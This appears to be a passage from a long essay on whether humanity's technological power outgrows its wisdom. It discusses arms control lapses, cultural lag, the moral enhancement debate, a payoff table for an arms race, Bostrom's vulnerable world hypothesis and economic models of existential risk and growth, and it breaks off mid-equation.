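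Classifying these cases takes judgment. A long list of near misses can mean that the safeguards are weak, or that there are many safeguards and some always work. Governments also release records slowly and selectively. Still, enough episodes depended on one person that luck is part of the explanation, though it cannot be all of it, because Kennedy, Khrushchev and others also deliberately showed restraint.

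Decisions that states make outside a crisis are also evidence of collective judgment, because they do not depend on who happened to be on duty. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty had already weakened by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. He later offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China.

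Control lag measures only the time until the first control, so it misses any later loss of controls. For nuclear arsenals, the lag ended in 1972, when SALT I set limits. But governments can let a treaty lapse, and they can't undo the knowledge of how to build a warhead. Losing a control takes less time than gaining one, which gives some support to the claim that power has outpaced judgment, even if judgment often improves.

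In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev adopted in 1985. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and they announced no negotiations on arms reduction. China has always refused three-way talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, at about 620 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the other two. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

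## Why would judgment grow more slowly than technology?

Haldane hoped that danger would teach people better judgment, but it won't if something keeps their judgment slow to improve however many warnings they receive. Writers have proposed five causes of this slowness. All five could be true at once, but they would need different remedies, and one casts doubt on whether "lack of wisdom" is the right description of the problem.

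### Knowledge that accumulates

Engineers build on what earlier engineers learned. Someone who buys a computer benefits from a century of physics without studying any, and a student can learn in a year the calculus that mathematicians took generations to work out. People do not inherit patience and fairness this way. The children of wise parents have to learn prudence for themselves, and when a leader who learned caution in a crisis retires, their successors lose much of it. If technical knowledge accumulates while each generation has to learn judgment afresh, power will outgrow wisdom even if nobody becomes more foolish.

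Invention also speeds up as inventions accumulate, because new devices mostly combine old ones. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, the Society for the History of Technology's memorial to the American sociologist, he expected inventions to accumulate roughly exponentially for this reason. Ten elements can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Ogburn doubted that religion or family life accumulates in the same way, and he thought government did so only to some extent.

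The best evidence comes from comparing moral and technological progress over very long periods. The moral philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think the gap between power and morality threatens human survival. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they observe that people have improved little morally since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has come. They suggest that moral teaching achieves so little because people must not only know what is good but also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and dislike of outsiders, and a book can pass on the knowledge more easily than the motive.

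Gains in judgment may also be easier to lose. Persson and Savulescu point to Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, where hostility between groups that had lived side by side turned into mass killing. Technical knowledge can disappear too. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency in charge of nuclear weapons had forgotten how to make a material used in one of its warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experienced staff had left. The agency did relearn the process, which is easier than rebuilding a society's habits of trust.

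The main objection is that judgment also accumulates, in rules and institutions. Investigators have turned the lessons of past airline crashes into checklists, so new pilots benefit from them without having lived through the crashes. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argue that people overlook such gains because they stop noticing a moral improvement once they have organised their lives around it. They reject the claim that little has changed since the first great moral teachers and date most of the progress to the last 250 years or so. Because moral teaching is ten times older than that, they credit the progress to the conditions and institutions that let sound moral reasoning take effect.

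If they are right, the contrast between tools and virtues applies to individuals but less to collective judgment. The question is then why the institutions that preserve judgment appear so late.

### Institutions that adapt late

In 1922 Ogburn offered an explanation for this delay, which he called "cultural lag", a term now in common use. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from "adaptive" culture, the laws, customs and organisations that people use to live with it. When material culture changes, adaptive culture usually has to change too, and society is poorly adjusted until it does.

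His best-documented case was industrial accidents. Factories and railways made work much more dangerous, and Ogburn cited an estimate of about 25,000 fatal accidents in American industry in 1913. Under the old liability rules, an injured worker generally had to sue the employer. An Illinois commission found that only 53 percent of the workers who received compensation had been paid within two years. Germany had introduced automatic compensation in 1884, but most American states did so only after 1910. The remedy was already known, so the delay must have had another cause.

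Ogburn gave several reasons why such delays are common. Many state legislatures met only every two years. Reform also has to pass through the whole society, even when only one class feels the need for it, and in this case employers would bear the cost. He added that people attach moral value to established customs, which makes them harder to replace than a machine. An old law also stays in force until someone repeals it, unlike an old machine, which loses its buyers when a better one arrives.

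Critics object that the theory treats technology as the sole driver of history. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory*, a student textbook, distinguishes hard determinism, the view that technology governs society, from soft determinism, the view that technology drives change but people can still influence the results. Ogburn's view is closer to soft determinism, because he thought only that the first change is usually material in modern times. Even this weaker view understates how often institutions act first. The US government decided to build an atomic bomb, then created the laboratories and recruited the scientists who made one. When a state commissions a technology, its slowness in controlling that technology is partly a choice.

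The psychologist Floyd Allport admired the idea of cultural lag, but he complained in *Social Change*, a 1924 review, that Ogburn treated culture as something separate from human action. That criticism matters for the argument about power and wisdom, since a phrase like "institutions lagged" can hide that particular people delayed a reform because it would have cost them money.

Others thought Ogburn's concept of cultural lag too subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* traces how it stayed popular from the 1920s to the 1950s despite this criticism. Saying that a law lags requires a view of what the law ought to be, and Ogburn's examples included the opinion that American workers would be stronger in industry-wide unions than in craft unions. He conceded that such cases often depend on argument. Control lag avoids part of this problem because it can be measured without defining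 an ideal law.

### Actions that reach further than foresight

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas traced the problem to ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier moral codes dealt with neighbours and contemporaries. The consequences of an act were close at hand, so anyone of good will could know enough to behave well. He thought modern technology changed this by extending the consequences of human action much further. Plutonium, for example, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the people who produce it affect distant generations, and traditional rules about neighbours were not made for that.

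Jonas held that people's power to act now exceeds their ability to predict what their acts will do. Predicting a technology's effects takes more knowledge than inventing it, because the forecaster also has to understand everything the technology affects. The chemists who made CFCs, for example, knew the molecule exactly, but to foresee the damage to the ozone layer they would also have needed to understand the upper atmosphere, which is far more complicated.

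Jonas concluded that people have a duty to acquire foresight and to admit how little they have. He argued that when humanity's future is at stake, they should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones, because the harm from being too hopeful could be irreversible. His term for deliberately using fear to discover what people value was "heuristics of fear."

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added a problem of timing now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. If he was right, control will come late even where officials are intelligent and public-spirited.

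The dilemma describes CFCs well, but it does not explain every long delay in controlling a technology. Health experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, when the fuel was new and a ban would have cost little, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb understood much of the danger before they tested it. In both cases people foresaw the danger but did not act on it. Biologists at Asilomar showed that ignorance need not prevent early control either, because they could set strict rules first and relax them later.

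Another difficulty with Jonas's advice is that almost any policy, including abandoning a technology, has a frightening forecast. A rule of always deferring to the worst forecast might forbid both using nuclear reactors and, for fear of climate change, giving them up. The rule helps only when one option carries a much graver danger than the others, and judging that takes the foresight Jonas thought people lacked.

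### Minds that evolved in small groups

Persson and Savulescu use human evolution to explain why judgment grows slowly. For most of human history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, with tools that affected only their surroundings. They argue that human moral psychology adapted to that life and has changed little since, so people care most about kin and friends, respond more to one known victim than to a statistic, and neglect the distant future. Persson and Savulescu made this argument in a 2008 paper and developed it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) restates it as a gap between humanity's collective cognitive and moral abilities.

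The argument depends on the premise that harming is easier than benefiting. Any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu explain this by comparing a life to a house of cards. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, whereas preserving it requires keeping them all in place. The World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, and they think terrorists could spread it through the world's airports far more quickly. A state could end all worthwhile life on Earth with nuclear weapons, but no one can guarantee that such life will continue forever.

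The bioethicist John Harris rejects as absurd the premise that harming people is easier than helping them. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, cites Jasper Schuringa, who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, probably saving them all within moments. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could do this only because a bomber happened to be on his flight, while opportunities to kill come every day. They seem right about opportunity. But the premise is about how much damage a rare person could cause and leaves open how rare such people are. Nearly all drivers, for example, go through life without using their cars as weapons.

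Persson and Savulescu argue that as science advances, ever smaller groups become able to kill millions. Only a few people need to want to, and in a population of billions some will. Cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to make people think better, would speed up science and give small groups this ability sooner. Persson and Savulescu conclude that making people cleverer without making them more moral raises the risk of mass killing.

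Harris took Persson and Savulescu to be recommending that cognitive enhancement wait. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton objected that faster science may make moral enhancement possible, and Gordon and Ragonese make a similar point in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu replied in 2011 that they had called scientific progress worse in only one respect, and that researchers should pursue both kinds of enhancement together. But they think that since the mid-twentieth century further technological progress has been bad on balance, and will be as long as people cannot handle its weapons responsibly.

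Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu propose moral bioenhancement as a remedy, using drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They believe both traits have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to resemble each other in their sense of justice. They admit that the techniques don't exist yet and may come too late.

Harris's best-known objection concerns freedom. He quotes Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that a person who cannot choose wrongly deserves no credit for choosing well. Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, then a treatment that leads them to do what they believe is right more often takes no freedom away. If people are free only because causes do not fully determine their choices, then a treatment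 cannot fully determine those choices either. They compare an enhanced person to someone who is already very good, whom nobody considers less free.

The reply works for treatments that strengthen a person's own motives. It works less well for the God Machine, another of Persson and Savulescu's thought experiments, in which a computer predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they concede that the machine would restrict freedom but defend it because it would protect victims. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) adds that Harris gives inconsistent reasons for valuing the freedom to do wrong. This dispute is about whether the treatment is acceptable, so a person could side with Harris and still believe that evolved psychology causes the gap.

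Buchanan and Powell challenge that belief. They argue that a trait can be an adaptation and still develop differently in different environments. Some water fleas grow armour only when they detect chemical traces of a predator. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders likewise develops when people grow up amid signs of threat, such as infectious disease, scarcity or propaganda about an enemy, and that moral concern widens where people are safe and prosperous.

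Buchanan and Powell's main evidence is that moral concern has widened far too fast for genetic change to explain. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to abolish slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Buchanan and Powell also cite legal limits on animal experiments, the human rights system, and the near absence of war between developed democracies, though they acknowledge that scholars dispute the cause of that peace.

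In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) reply that people's conduct falls short of official morality. They note that only a few rich countries give the 0.7 percent of national income that the United Nations asks for as aid. They add that a theory about hostility to outsiders does not explain other biases. Parents favour their own children even when no enemy threatens, and people neglect the distant future in peacetime too.

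The second reply is stronger here, because existential risk largely concerns the distant future. Buchanan and Powell answer that institutions can offset such biases without removing them, as when liability law gives a company a reason to consider harm it might cause years from now. They also doubt that drugs would help. Oxytocin, a hormone often proposed for this purpose, can increase loyalty to one's own group and hostility to others.

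They then point out an inconsistency. Giving moral enhancement to whole populations quickly, including hostile states and terrorist groups, would require political unity and powerful enforcement, which Persson and Savulescu consider out of reach. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) describes a similar circular problem, in which unenhanced people, with all their faults, would have to write the programme's rules. Russell's story of the benevolence injection illustrates the same problem.

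By 2017 the two sides had moved closer together. Persson and Savulescu describe biomedical means as one part of a wider effort, and perhaps not the most important. Buchanan and Powell accept them as one possible tool but warn that new institutions may also come too late. The evidence that people's concern has widened counts against the idea that evolution has fixed human judgment at a prehistoric level, but it is weaker evidence that people have learned to care about risks to the distant future.

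### Wise rivals who race anyway

The explanations so far all assume that somebody judges badly, but rivals can also reach a disastrous result when each judges well, as a simple game shows.

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build a dangerous new technology. A country that builds it gains 15 points, and its rival loses 15. If both build, these effects cancel out. But each country that builds also adds a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both would lose 200 points, an expected loss of 10 each. A country that builds therefore gains 5 points (15 − 10), and its rival loses 25 (15 + 10). The table shows the results, with A's payoff first.

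| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −25, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −25 | −20, −20 |

If B holds back, A gains 5 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 20 by building and 25 by holding back. A therefore does better by building whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and each loses 20, although both would have been better off if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a coordination failure.

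Neither country has made a mistake. Both know the exact risk, and more careful thought would lead them to the same decision. Knowing the risk would stop them only if it were larger. Both keep racing while each builder's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 7.5 percent. Above that, the expected loss exceeds the advantage of 15, and a prudent country would hold back on its own.

This gives a way to tell poor judgment from coordination failure, which is to ask whether a country would change course if it learned all the facts while its rival's behaviour stayed the same. If so, it had judged poorly. If it would carry on but would sign an agreement that bound both sides, the problem is coordination. In the example, two governments that believed the risk was 5 percent when it was really 10 would be racing because of poor judgment, and a good scientific report could end the race.

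Real cases mix error with coordination failure. During the 1960 presidential campaign, Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by late 1961 American intelligence had found that the United States was well ahead. That part of the arms race came from error, but even with accurate counts, each side would have had reason to fear disarming alone. Leaded petrol, by contrast, was hardly a coordination failure between states, since no foreign rival stopped the US government from banning it in 1925.

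Some kinds of wisdom solve the game. If A gives B's losses more than a fifth of the weight it gives its own, it will not build, whatever B does, because building gains A 5 and costs B 25. This is the kindliness that Russell said could save the world. Yet concern for others is not always enough, because two benevolent governments could still race out of mistrust. If both care equally about everyone, but each believes the world would lose a further 30 points if the other alone had the technology, then each prefers that neither builds but will build if it expects the other to.

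Patience can also help. If the countries face the same choice every year and can see what the other did, each can threaten to build every year from then on if the other ever builds. In this example, the threat works if each country values next year's payoff at more than a fifth of this year's. It fails if the first country to build wins so decisively that its rival can't retaliate, or if building is easy to hide.

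The history of nuclear testing fits this account. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspectors, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The test ban of 1963 lasted because it covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on how to inspect them. The leaders were no wiser about one kind of test than the other, and what they could agree on depended largely on what they could verify.

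Someone could take the game as a refutation of Sagan, because if perfectly prudent players can destroy themselves, a lack of wisdom does not explain the danger, and wiser leaders might not reduce it. This objection is sound against anyone who places the gap between power and wisdom in the minds of individuals. It does not apply to Ord, who counts institutions that jointly bind rivals as part of wisdom, so on his view two players can each be wise but lack wisdom as a pair.

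Ord's move risks making the claim empty, because any bad outcome could then count as a failure of wisdom. The claim still has content if it implies two things that could turn out to be false, namely that the means of making binding commitments grow more slowly than technology, and that rivals who have such means avoid results that others do not. The failed moratorium and the lasting treaty are modest evidence for the second.

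One reason to expect collective judgment to grow more slowly than technology is that a single country can introduce a technology, but a ban usually needs the consent of every country able to break it. If ten countries decide independently and each has a 20 percent chance of choosing to build a technology, the chance that at least one builds it is about 89 percent. Real governments influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative, but the imbalance remains. It would slow the growth of collective judgment even if each country's own judgment were excellent.

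### Remedies

If judgment grows slowly because it dies with the people who learned it, societies should preserve more of it in lasting forms, such as standing institutions with good records, and teach the rest, as Russell hoped. Ogburn's theory supports building institutions that can change quickly. For example, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds them all, without sending a new treaty to every parliament.

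Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies they can easily modify or abandon once they discover a mistake. Jonas wanted outright restraint wherever an error could end humanity. The two rules are compatible if societies apply Collingridge's to ordinary risks and Jonas's to the few that allow no correction.

Persson and Savulescu want research into moral enhancement. Buchanan and Powell would reduce the conditions that make people fear outsiders, through public health, economic security and reliable courts, and Buchanan later wrote a book arguing for this approach. Calderini (2023), in *Allen Buchanan, Our Moral Fate (2020)*, reports Buchanan's view that people can improve morality best by designing better institutions. One advantage is that governments already know how to do much of this.

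The remedy for a race between rivals is an agreement with inspections and penalties. In the game above, if every violation is punished, a penalty of more than 5 points makes holding back the better choice for both countries. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 10 points. The other remedies partly depend on this one. A country that became more cautious alone would lose 25 points instead of 20, so its leaders would struggle to defend their restraint to citizens until they could show that the rival was holding back too.

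## Does power without matching wisdom make catastrophe more likely?

Even if power keeps outgrowing judgment for any of these five reasons, catastrophe need not become more likely. Telephones spread across the world without any matching growth in wisdom, and nobody's survival was at stake. Showing that the gap is dangerous requires showing that certain technologies would be ruinous in the hands of people who judge no better than they do now.

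### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

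In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out for a walk. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his main illustration, "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.

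Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make with materials such as glass and batteries. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments would probably have tried to ban glass and batteries only after several cities had been destroyed. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, states then keep order with informants, constant raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb any more. Nobody in 1933 knew whether bombs would be easy or hard to make, and more prudence would not have made them harder to make.

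Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, so that many act from self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly.

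Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That threshold is far short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

He sorts the possible black balls by how they would do their damage.

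| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to do something devastating |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people each gain from a small harm, and the harms add up |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead |

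A Type 1 technology does not have to be very easy to use if a single use does enough damage. A five-person team that needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb might not threaten civilization. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from one release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last no more than a few years.

The safe first strike is a variation on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could hit back after a surprise attack, largely because neither could find the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that attacked first might have survived almost unharmed, and each would have had reason to strike first. In the warming example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees.

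In the strangelets case, a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into another form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but Bostrom points out that careful calculations can have hidden flaws. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 million tons of TNT, give or take 2 million. The yield was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. In 1942, Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and that calculation happened to be right.

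These types call for different kinds of wisdom. Types 2a and 2b are coordination failures, like the arms race in which two prudent countries both build weapons. Type 0 is an error that better science might have caught. In Type 1, the few people who judged badly would destroy civilization even if nearly everyone else judged well. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today.

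Bostrom guesses that moral enhancement that halved the residual, the pool of would-be attackers, would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers devastation would take. If the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely, halving the pool moves it about a third of the way down one of six steps, or 5 percent of the range. Making a few governments more peaceable would help much more with Type 2a, where only a few actors matter.

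### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He regards stopping technology altogether as unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, though he favours holding back particular dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives offers only partial protection. That leaves policing good enough to catch nearly every would-be destroyer, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake.

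Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software monitors the feeds, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He says this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output, though at 2019 market exchange rates it was a little over 1 percent. To remove the danger of a safe first strike, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then send inspectors. A pathogen that one person could release might require both the policing and the world authority, because a single state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

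Bostrom concedes that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and that people who knew everything was on record might stop saying anything unconventional. He also accepts that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and that stronger control at home could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason in favour of the system.

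That reason is weaker than it looks because the bar for devastation is low. Humanity could recover from losing 15 percent of its people, but it might never recover from a tyranny that watches everyone, and a permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe. A government could therefore protect its citizens from a temporary disaster while exposing them to a permanent one. Surveillance is also a kind of power, so by Sagan's reasoning, whoever runs the Panopticon would need more wisdom than any government has yet shown. Heavy surveillance might also embitter some of the people it was meant to restrain.

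Bostrom doubts that states would have time to respond if they waited until a black ball appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system would take years to build. Governments also failed for decades to remove most nuclear weapons, although everybody acknowledged the threat. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that even this would make oppression more likely.

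The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical of the claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He says he has not seen a data series showing this trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else of the kind. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. Gene synthesis prices come closest to such a series, but they track only one ingredient and are a poor measure of harm. However, danger can also grow in sudden jumps. A plot of the largest bomb's power up to July 1945 would have given no warning of the atomic bombings that August. Hanson's objection is good against people who claim the danger is already visibly rising, but weaker against Bostrom, who claims only that a jump is possible.

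### An illustrative model

Bostrom's typology describes how a catastrophe could happen but not how the chance of one changes as power and wisdom grow. A small invented model makes that easier to see. Let P be power and W be wisdom, both starting at 1, and let the hazard in each decade, meaning the probability of catastrophe given survival up to then, be

hazard = 1% × P / W

In the model, power doubles every decade and wisdom every three decades. The last column shows a version introduced later, in which protective uses of power grow as fast as harmful ones.

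| Decade | P | W | Hazard | Chance of surviving through this decade | Hazard if protection keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6% | 97% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.0 | 4.0% | 91% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.5 | 6.3% | 85% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 | 10.1% | 77% | 0.3% |

After five decades, people are about three times as wise as they were, but the hazard is still ten times as high. The chance of surviving all six decades, 0 to 5, is about 77 percent. By the tenth decade the formula gives a hazard above 100 percent, so it can't be taken literally over long periods. If wisdom also doubled every decade, the hazard would stay at 1 percent per decade, but a catastrophe would still be more likely than not within about 690 years, so long-term survival requires the hazard to fall.

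But the formula builds in its conclusion by counting all power as dangerous, including vaccines. Suppose instead that P is split into harmful and protective uses, and the hazard is 1 percent times the harmful uses, divided by the protective uses and by wisdom. If both kinds of use double every decade, they cancel out and the hazard is 1 percent divided by W. It falls to about 0.3 percent after five decades, the chance of surviving all six decades is about 96 percent, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 95 percent. People become safer even though the gap between power and wisdom grows as much as before. If wisdom doubles every thirty years and harmful uses double every ten, protective uses need to double only every fifteen years to keep the hazard level.

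The result also depends on how much a given amount of wisdom reduces the hazard. If the first formula divided by W cubed instead of W, the hazard would stay at 1 percent, because W cubed doubles every decade. So slow growth in wisdom is enough if small gains reduce the hazard a lot. Leaving W out altogether might suit a hidden danger that no amount of care could have revealed. The hazard would then reach 32 percent by decade 5, survival would be about 49 percent, and no gain in wisdom would change either figure. The premise that the gap raises existential risk therefore holds only if harm outgrows defence and wisdom makes a real difference to the outcome.

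The power to cause harm probably outgrows defence in some fields but not others. No state can block a large missile attack, so protection against nuclear war depends almost entirely on judgment. Defence against disease is more encouraging. In January 2020 researchers designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, though the virus had killed well over a million people by then.

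### Why richer societies might be safer

The model so far fixes in advance how fast protection grows. Societies choose how much to spend on it, though, and Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, then at Columbia University, worked out what would happen if they chose well. Aschenbrenner (2020) reissued the argument as a working paper. In it, the hazard at time t is

δₜ = δ̄ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

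Here C is the world's total consumption, and H is its total output of safety goods. Safety goods are anything that lowers the risk, from pollution controls to non-proliferation treaties. The exponent ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption rises by 1 percent, and β is the percentage by which it falls when safety goods rise by 1 percent. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard.

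If consumption and safety goods both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2 to the power ε − β. If ε exceeds β by 0.5, the hazard rises by 41 percent. Aschenbrenner says this difference measures the world's fragility. When a growing society always spends the same share of its resources on safety, the hazard shrinks towards zero if β is larger and grows without limit if ε is larger.

Rich societies have a reason to raise the share of consumption they give up to lower risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, while being alive to enjoy what they have matters more. Economists often use a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ = 2 and consumption, C, is measured so that life at C = 1 is no better than death, the value of a year of life is 1 − 1/C. A society that consumes 2 units and gives up a tenth of them loses 11 percent of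 the value of living that year, while one that consumes 20 and gives up a tenth loses 0.6 percent. If each values its future at fifty years of life at its current consumption, the poorer society should make the sacrifice only when it lowers that year's risk by more than 0.22 percentage points, and the richer one when it lowers the risk by more than 0.012 points.

As a society grows richer, the risk it faces can rise and then fall. While it is poor, it sensibly adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive and spends little or nothing on safety. Past some level of wealth it begins to give up consumption for safety, and eventually it does so fast enough to outweigh the new dangers. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, by analogy with a similar claim about pollution. Even people who discount the future at an ordinary rate buy more safety as they grow richer, so the pattern doesn't depend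 on a patient planner. If this is right, humanity could get through the time of perils by becoming wealthier, without becoming wiser.

However, Aschenbrenner finds that nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe if ε exceeds β by too much and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), he and Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, add that under their assumptions humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1. They set γ at 1.5, a central estimate in the economics literature.

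Their illustration starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts the hazard at about 0.1 percent a year today. The hazard rises until around 2049 and then declines, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. They chose some of the numbers to make the picture clear, so it is not a forecast. The danger also lasts much longer than "time of perils" suggests. The hazard grows by 2 percent a year before the peak, but their formula has it falling by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

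Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually makes survival more likely, even if it raises the risk for a while. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can be worth a higher annual risk because people get rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner, which leaves fewer dangerous years to live through. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stood still, any constant risk, however small, would eventually prove fatal. They also imagine setting the world back to 1924, in which case people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

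That argument treats danger as coming from having a technology, whereas in Bostrom's urn analogy it comes from discovering one. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a study of AI regulation, Gan (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of each month spent at a given level of capability, from step hazard, the danger of each advance to a higher level. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and doesn't reduce step hazard unless people use the time to make the later steps safer.

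Trammell and Aschenbrenner also examine the case where faster invention raises the yearly risk. If doubling the pace of invention less than doubles the yearly risk, going faster still lowers the total risk. If it exactly doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, and if it more than doubles it, the total rises. They acknowledge that in this case the effect of acceleration is ambiguous even when policy is optimal, and that stopping would be the safest path. In a further revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists, and that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero.

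### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the economic argument is one of the best for a time of perils, but in *High risk, low reward* he gives several reasons to doubt Aschenbrenner's original version of it.

He objects that consumption is the wrong cause. It does drive climate change, but people who think existential risk is high worry mostly about artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens, and those dangers grow with what researchers know how to do. Replacing consumption with technology in the equation would be a substantial change. In Aschenbrenner's model, technology is an input to production and consumption is an output, so a result proved for one may not hold for the other.

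Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version largely meets this objection. They rewrite the hazard as

δₜ = δ̄ × Aₜ^α × xₜ^β

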